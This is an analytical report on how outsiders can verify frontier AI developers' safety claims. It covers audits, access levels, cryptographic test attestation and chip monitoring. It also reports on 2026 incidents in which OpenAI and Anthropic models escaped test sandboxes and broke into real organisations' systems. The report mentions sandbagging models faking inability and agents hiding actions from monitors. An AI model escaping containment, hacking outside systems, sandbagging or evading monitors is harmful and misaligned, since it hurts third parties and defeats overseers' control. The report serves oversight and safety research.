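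One proposed trial would add internal evidence to the tests that outsiders already run before a model's release. A developer would supply a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95, along with two other kinds of internal evidence, and an independent checker would try to reproduce all three. The probe in *AgentDecept* would meet that threshold even though it misses four-fifths of deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The trial would also cover only claims that a test set can decide, such as the behavioural claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. It could teach researchers a lot about internal evidence, but it wouldn't show that a model has no hidden objective.

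### Making a claim that someone can check

A developer can often avoid the problem by claiming less. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are enough for bounded claims, and praise AI Verify for mostly keeping to them. A lender, for example, could claim only that its model's approval rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points on a specified set of 5,000 loan applications.

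Another option is a safety case based on inability. If a model can't write working malicious software, it can't use such software to pursue a hidden objective, so the assessor doesn't need to know its objectives. Inability is also a claim of absence, and a sandbagging model could fake it. In the experiments by Taylor and colleagues, training on one correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, so a developer could do this before measuring a capability, without first checking whether the model was sandbagging. But models that researchers have trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that do so on their own. The safety case also stops holding once a model gains the capability.

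Formal verification would replace testing with proof. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, counts both justifications and guarantees as verification. A proof would be a guarantee, but it needs a precise specification. Engineers can write such a specification for a payment limit. Researchers have also proved narrow facts about small neural networks, for example that no sufficiently small change to a particular image will alter its label.

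A proof that no prompt can make a language model explain how to build a weapon would need an exact definition of such an explanation and would have to cover every prompt. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten pieces, too many to test one at a time. The proof would need a mathematical way to cover them all at once, and nobody has shown how to do that for a leading model. A proof that a model has no hidden objective would also need a formal definition of "hidden objective", and there is no agreed one.

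A developer can also design the system to limit the damage if the model has a hidden objective, an approach known as AI control. The $500 limit in the payment software works this way. Where no fixed rule can identify a harmful action, a monitor can watch for one. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and secretly instructed some to carry out a harmful one as well. Their best probes distinguished steps towards the secret task from ordinary steps with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of scenarios and 0.980 in another. The best monitors that read only the agents' visible actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. In one comparison at a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor that read only visible actions.

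The agents were following instructions, so the probe might respond differently to a model with an objective of its own. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms could be a problem in real use. Even so, a detection rate on stated scenarios is an engineering claim, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement, though for a commercial model it would need the developer's permission to read the activations.

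## What outside checkers can establish, and with what access

That permission matters because a developer's test result, even an honest one, is only an assertion until someone else can check it. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests. The developer tests it on 20 different sets of 100 requests and publishes the best score, which will typically be about 95%. The published score is accurate, but it makes the miss rate look half as large as it is. A reader who sees only that score doesn't know about the other 19 tests, or whether the developer tested the version it sells.

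An outsider could find the problem by testing the filter on new requests or by reading the log of all 20 tests. These require different kinds of access.

### Four levels of access

Evaluators have black-box access to a model if they can only send requests and read the answers, and white-box access if they can examine everything inside it. Grey-box access falls between the two.

| Access | A claim it can settle | A claim it cannot settle |
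|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The public version refuses 95% of the requests in a stated test set | The model couldn't help with an attack if its safeguards failed |
| Documents and staff interviews | The company's records show that the head of safety approved the release beforehand | The test scores in those records are correct |
| Partial internals, such as the model without its safeguards, its raw reasoning or samples of test logs | The output classifier stops 80% of the harmful answers that the model gives in a stated test | A probe that reads the model's activations works as well as the developer reports |
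| Full weights and activations | The probe catches 94% of the lies in a stated test set | The model has no hidden objective |

Some facts can be checked only with access to the company, however much access a checker has to the model. A checker with the full weights but no company documents can't find out who approved the release, and even a complete study of one model won't reveal whether the company's staff use a more dangerous one.

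Checkers also need enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers.

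### What a frontier AI audit would cover

The most detailed proposal for outside checks is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check, using non-public information, of a developer's safety and security claims and of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that develop through people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence.

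Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- **The wrong model:** The auditor tests the company's best-known product and misses an internal version with fewer restrictions.
- **A later change:** The company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
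- **An unsafe combination:** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat causes harm when software connects it to a series of tools.
- **The wrong boundary:** The company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly.

An audit would cover the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

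| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with classifiers on or off; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and actual practice | Already possible |
| 2: moderate | At least several months; partial internals, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Selective reporting of good results; staff ignoring procedures | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
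| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

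The dates for the top two levels assume significant investment soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At level 1, an auditor might report that a three-week test found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyber attack. At level 2, the auditor could report that it repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The level 2 checks would expose the developer in the opening example if the auditor's sample of the logs included enough of the 20 tests.

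The levels help readers see that some audits are more thorough than others, but they are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that a level 3 audit would catch most concealment. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or other organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit if audits became more common.

Hiring an outside firm isn't enough to meet the paper's conditions for independence. Lead auditors may not own shares directly in the company they audit, and other team members must disclose any they own. The fee can't depend on the result, and the audit firm should not rely heavily on one client or mix audits with consulting. People who move between a company and its auditor should have to wait before working on an audit. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Internal audit teams don't qualify as independent,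 so the internal teams in the White House accord would not meet these conditions on their own.

### What evaluators obtained in early 2026

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, though a few had more. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and government institutes in Britain and the United States had tried deeper access, including access to internal documents and models' written reasoning.

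For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to each participating developer's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR could therefore assess models that the public could not use. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies decided which non-public information the public report could include.

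In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR says this revealed several new vulnerabilities. The exercise tested safeguards directly, which a review of Anthropic's documents could not have done, but it covered only some of the monitoring systems.

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating research. The report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had summarised but not published, such as a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers therefore had a second opinion on the report's reasoning but couldn't check much of the evidence themselves.

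One round of testing isn't enough if the developer then changes its safeguards, as OpenAI did after the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model comes too late for some risks. A company's staff may use a model for months before the company releases it, and the danger may depend on whether the company's monitors cover all those uses. A test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

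### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify their safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The two companies have since carried out these pledges very differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

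Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. But it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Readers would then know that Anthropic had withheld something METR considered important.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but have similar rights to publish, while those at the lowest level do narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest level of access for its review of a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review published at that level is weaker evidence than one from METR, because readers can't be sure Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

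OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a more limited task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.
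- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training.

OpenAI says it gives assessors access to some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its team will work on site for six weeks. Apollo will have four months. But Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and choose which staff Apollo may interview.

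Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an assessor what it has missed, but this is harder if the company must first approve which employees it talks to. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

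In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the evaluators credible, but reasonably argues that it doesn't give them the employee-level access Altman pledged. The assessments can still settle specific questions. For example, Transluce could show that one of OpenAI's tests overlooks a form of deception without having access to the whole company. But four favourable reports on limited subjects would not establish that OpenAI as a whole manages its risks well.

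METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears closest to level 2 in the auditing proposal. It falls short of level 3, where no relevant part of the company would be off limits. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place because they offer deeper technical access than level 1 requires but are much narrower in scope than level 2.

Even a well-placed evaluator may be unable to make a company fix the problems it finds. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers also need measurement standards, ways to report failures to the people affected, and rules that make companies correct those failures. The FRONTIER act, a US House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

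### Checking a test without seeing the model

An embedded evaluator has to see confidential material, but two technical methods could let outsiders verify a test result without seeing the model that produced it.

The first is an attested audit, which Schnabl and others describe in *Attestable Audits* (2025). It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. A typical audit would work like this:

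1. **The two sides agree on a test program.** They both inspect its code to make sure it won't leak the model or the test questions.
2. **They record fingerprints.** A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights would produce a different fingerprint.
3. **The hardware proves what it is running.** It signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint, using a secret key built into the chip.
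4. **Both sides send encrypted files.** The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the questions. Only the approved program can decrypt them.
5. **The program runs the test.** The hardware then signs a statement containing the result and the fingerprints of the program, model and questions.
6. **Anyone can check the signature.** A reader needs the chip maker's public key but not the model.

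The signed statement establishes that this test ran on this model and gave this result. The developer can't swap in a safer model halfway through. It also never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them.

The method still depends on the chip's security. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected simple versions of the method to be available soon but warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced government. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried secure evaluations on protected Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

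The second method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which hides the weights but prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights gave the stated answer.

In one common type of proof, the developer turns the calculation into two polynomials, which are formulas such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. If every step of the calculation is correct, the polynomials are identical, and if any step is wrong, they differ. After the developer has committed to both, the checker picks a random value of *x* and compares them there. Two different polynomials of degree one million or less can agree at no more than one million values of *x*. If the checker picks from 10¹⁸ possible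 values, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most

10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹²,

or one in a trillion. The developer mixes in random numbers so that the values the checker sees reveal nothing about the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. Its main disadvantage is that producing the proof takes much more computation than running the model, so it is hard to use for thousands of questions on a large model.

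Neither method shows that the test was any good. The signature or proof would be equally valid whether the model got a perfect score on 1,000 easy questions or 1,000 hard ones. The methods also don't show that customers are using the model that passed. Establishing that would also require proof that the servers answering customers run a model with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint would need to cover the system prompt and classifiers too, since changing those could make the same model more dangerous.

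Without such proof, an auditor can compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and public models, as level 2 of the auditing proposal suggests. This is easier to arrange but less certain. Every update changes these patterns, even a harmless one, so the company would then have to repeat the test or persuade the auditor that the old result still applied.

### Checking how a company or country uses its chips

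A signed test result provides no evidence about models that the developer never submitted. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so researchers have proposed checking how data centres use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into verifying that declared uses of the chips are accurately described and follow the rules, and verifying that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

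Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above one million chip-hours, and a data centre has 10,000 chips. In 30 days it has 7.2 million chip-hours available. The operator declares what it did with 6.9 million of them and says the chips were idle for the other 300,000.

The checker picks 300 equal-sized pieces of the declared work at random and reruns them in a data centre that both sides trust. If 1% of the declared pieces were false, the checker would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A clean result therefore suggests that no more than 1% of the declared work, or 69,000 chip-hours, was false. With the 300,000 supposedly idle hours included, at most 369,000 could have gone to a secret run, well below one million.

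But three such data centres would have a combined 1.1 million or so unexplained chip-hours, enough for a forbidden run if they worked together. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training across several sites could make this a serious problem, and that checkers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The calculation also assumes that the checker knows about every chip.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods of checking: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The last three need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because staff may stay loyal or lie well. A determined state could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers make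 substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in. They estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure device for monitoring chips in less than two years, but that the vast majority of the methods they examined would need years of research. Both papers consider governments that try to cheat, so a national regulator checking a cooperative company might not need such strong protection.

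Even under perfect monitoring, a company could train a dangerous model with fewer than one million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this when they leave the choice of effective rules to other research.

### Security, cost and who pays

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A spy could bribe or hack anyone who can read a model's weights, and an auditor who works for several companies could carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Companies planning a merger, for example, use "clean teams", who see confidential information but stay out of decisions in which it could create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work on monitored computers at the company's premises, and different auditors could see different parts of the system.

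These precautions reduce the risk without removing it, so a company may sometimes be right to refuse. In that case, the auditor can state which claims it could not check. If the company gives no adequate reason for refusing, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could get a better report by hiding its worst problem.

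Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, which could afford the audits. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. A small company might struggle to pay this, and a careful company that pays for audits could lose ground to a rival that doesn't. That is an argument for requiring comparable audits of all leading developers, with more expensive ones only where the possible harm justifies them.

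The hardest problem is that the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may worry that it will lose the next contract, or its access, if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

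Other professions often doubt an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's revenue. If every client paid the same fee, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and at least 11 to stay below 10%. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor that worked only for them might be unable to meet either limit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, which would protect independence less.

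They prefer to change who pays, and have called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. For example, all developers could pay into a fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, so those evaluators especially need the right to publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval.

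## The 2026 failures of test environments assumed to be isolated

Some safeguards take much less access to check than others. A sandbox, for example, must prevent anything inside it from reaching outside systems. Anyone who can run a program in the sandbox can test this by trying to contact an outside server, and one success shows that the sandbox has failed.

AI developers use sandboxes to test how well a model can attack computers. They switch off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure everything the model can do, so the sandbox becomes the main protection for the outside world. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models had left such tests and broken into real organisations' systems. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that similar cases have affected Google.

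Three questions help explain each failure: whether anyone had written the requirement down, checked it before use, and monitored it during use.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents built on these models were supposed to solve a set of problems inside a sandbox. Instead, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find answers there.

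In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that the sandbox had no direct internet connection but could access a shared internal service that supplied software. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service, which OpenAI had assumed would not become a way out.

The company had several chances to discover that this assumption was false.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
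|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have gained forbidden internet access, and an internal team notices some of it around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
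| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents to the breach |

When Hugging Face announced the breach, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

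OpenAI's report describes the purposes of the controls, including preventing uncontrolled outside connections. That description was written in August, after the test, so it doesn't show what the team had written down beforehand. OpenAI already did some security testing, but its account of the July repairs mentions no test of the whole boundary before the evaluations resumed.

Monitoring was in place and the June alert was correct, but the human response was inadequate. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communications in early July. By late May, an internal team had already observed what should have counted as a sandbox failure.

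The test also had a flaw that someone could have checked for in advance. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, and OpenAI considers them a significant reason the agents started probing the sandbox.

### Anthropic and its testing partner

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The most serious case exposed login details and several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

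In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, the security firm Irregular.

Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection until the July review. The prompts put the assumption in writing, but they didn't give engineers instructions for configuring the network. Anthropic's July account doesn't quote any specification agreed between the two companies.

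No one adequately checked the assumption that the test environments were isolated. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. Trying to open an ordinary public website from one of the affected machines would probably have been enough to reveal it.

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months.

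Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had detected the activity. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no sandbox failed, but a test that needs a live connection can't rely on isolation to protect outsiders.

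### The repairs in August and the escape in September

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it used the pause to strengthen and red-team its research environments. It also expanded its monitoring, using an estimated 20% more computing for the models it monitors. Under a new rule, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm.

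On 20 September, another research model exploited a configuration error during training to reach the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this in less than 15 minutes and a person soon began to review it. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

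The monitoring had clearly improved since July, when 11 days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. But if the September alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed. A drill with a simulated escape might have revealed beforehand that the automatic stop didn't work.

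| Failure | Was the requirement written down? | Did anyone check it before use? | Did anyone monitor it during use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Unclear what OpenAI had written before the incident | Some security testing, but no reported test of the whole boundary after the July repairs | Yes, but staff let a run continue after a correct alert |
| Anthropic, from January | In the model's prompt; no other specification quoted in the July account | Not adequately | Some tests live, but generally samples afterwards |
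| OpenAI, September | Yes, as a general rule in the August report | Yes, but the testing missed a configuration error | Yes, but the automatic stop failed |

### Whether these were ordinary configuration errors

Engineers in every industry sometimes leave a connection open by mistake, so we might learn little from these incidents about the difference between safeguards and promises. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The models had used an open connection after being told that none existed.

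This explains well how the openings arose in Anthropic's tests and in OpenAI's September run. It fits OpenAI's July incident less well, because those agents exploited previously unknown flaws. It also doesn't explain why the connection in Anthropic's tests stayed open for months. Verification is meant to find ordinary mistakes before they cause harm. If someone had tested the connection in January, Anthropic would have found a setting to correct before any break-ins occurred. Until someone tested it, the claim that the models had no internet access was unverified and deserved no more weight in a risk estimate than a promise on the company's website.

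Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, though it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but its behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had originally stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

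The sandbox and the models' training both failed, so an assessor who had counted on the training as a second safeguard would have underestimated the risk.

A sandbox still differs from a written commitment because someone with access can test whether it blocks connections. But the test has to match the abilities of the model inside. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection in July, so it could have passed the simple check that would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake. To find its weaknesses, a person or model of comparable skill had to try to break out. The test also has to be repeated because, as OpenAI points out, later changes to a system often introduce new gaps by accident.

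### The new controls and the evidence for them

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research environments, then resumed training on 1 October with a stored copy of parts of the web instead of live internet access.

The red teaming found many weaknesses that earlier checks had missed. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging, and that its agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, it says the agents found no route to the internet that they "could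 easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is a weaker claim than "nothing inside can reach outside systems", but more realistic for an environment that still has some outside connections.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

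Both companies tested their new monitors on past incidents. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, its system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

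These replays are useful, but the companies already knew what the monitors needed to find. The September escape was a better test of OpenAI's monitoring because it was new.

The measures also differ in what an outsider would have to do to check them.

| Measure | Kind | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training environment without live internet access | Safeguard | Try to reach an outside server from within, using the most capable models |
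| OpenAI's control for stopping a model's output, which it says acts within 35 seconds of an order | Safeguard | Give the order without warning and time the result |
| Anthropic's classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test | Safeguard | Stage new kinds of escape and count the misses |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts | Procedural measure | Plant an alert, or compare the times of past alerts and pauses |
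| Anthropic's rules for testing partners | Commitment to follow procedures | Inspect the partners' records and repeat their checks |

The 35-second control alone would not have ended the September run much sooner, because the 35 seconds begin only when a person or system orders a stop.

Anthropic's rules for partners address what went wrong in its tests. Partners should verify the network configuration before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved. They should also instruct the model in the prompt not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. Anthropic says it has resumed outside cyber evaluations with these practices in place. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

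### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment. OpenAI's proposal would apply earlier, during training. Both the September escape and the agents' first forbidden internet access, in May, happened during training.

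The guidelines cover three subjects, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises:

- **Alignment training:** Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit their test environments, and track whether models recognise tests.
- **Containment:** Developers should have versions of the model in training attack the sandbox, and should also red-team every service the model could touch.
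- **Monitoring:** A live system should detect misbehaviour, alert someone and pause the run automatically, while tamper-proof records preserve what the agents did.

Under OpenAI's proposed training safety guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Someone can test the automatic pause, but the veto is procedural and works only if a manager is willing to delay the company's own research. The guidelines don't cover models after training, whether staff or customers use them.

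In September, OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework. By 23 October, it was describing red teaming as part of the safety cases it used to decide whether training could proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company has introduced safety cases and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

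These statements are evidence that OpenAI has started to carry out its proposal, but they come from the company itself. An outsider would need to read a safety case and test some of its evidence to judge whether its argument is sound. Records of runs that managers delayed or refused would help show whether the reviews affected any decisions.

The conditions for relaxing the new controls are also vague. OpenAI will keep live internet access out of frontier training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

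OpenAI has since proposed a wider rule that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity scores to encourage a common standard, but outsiders can't verify them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.
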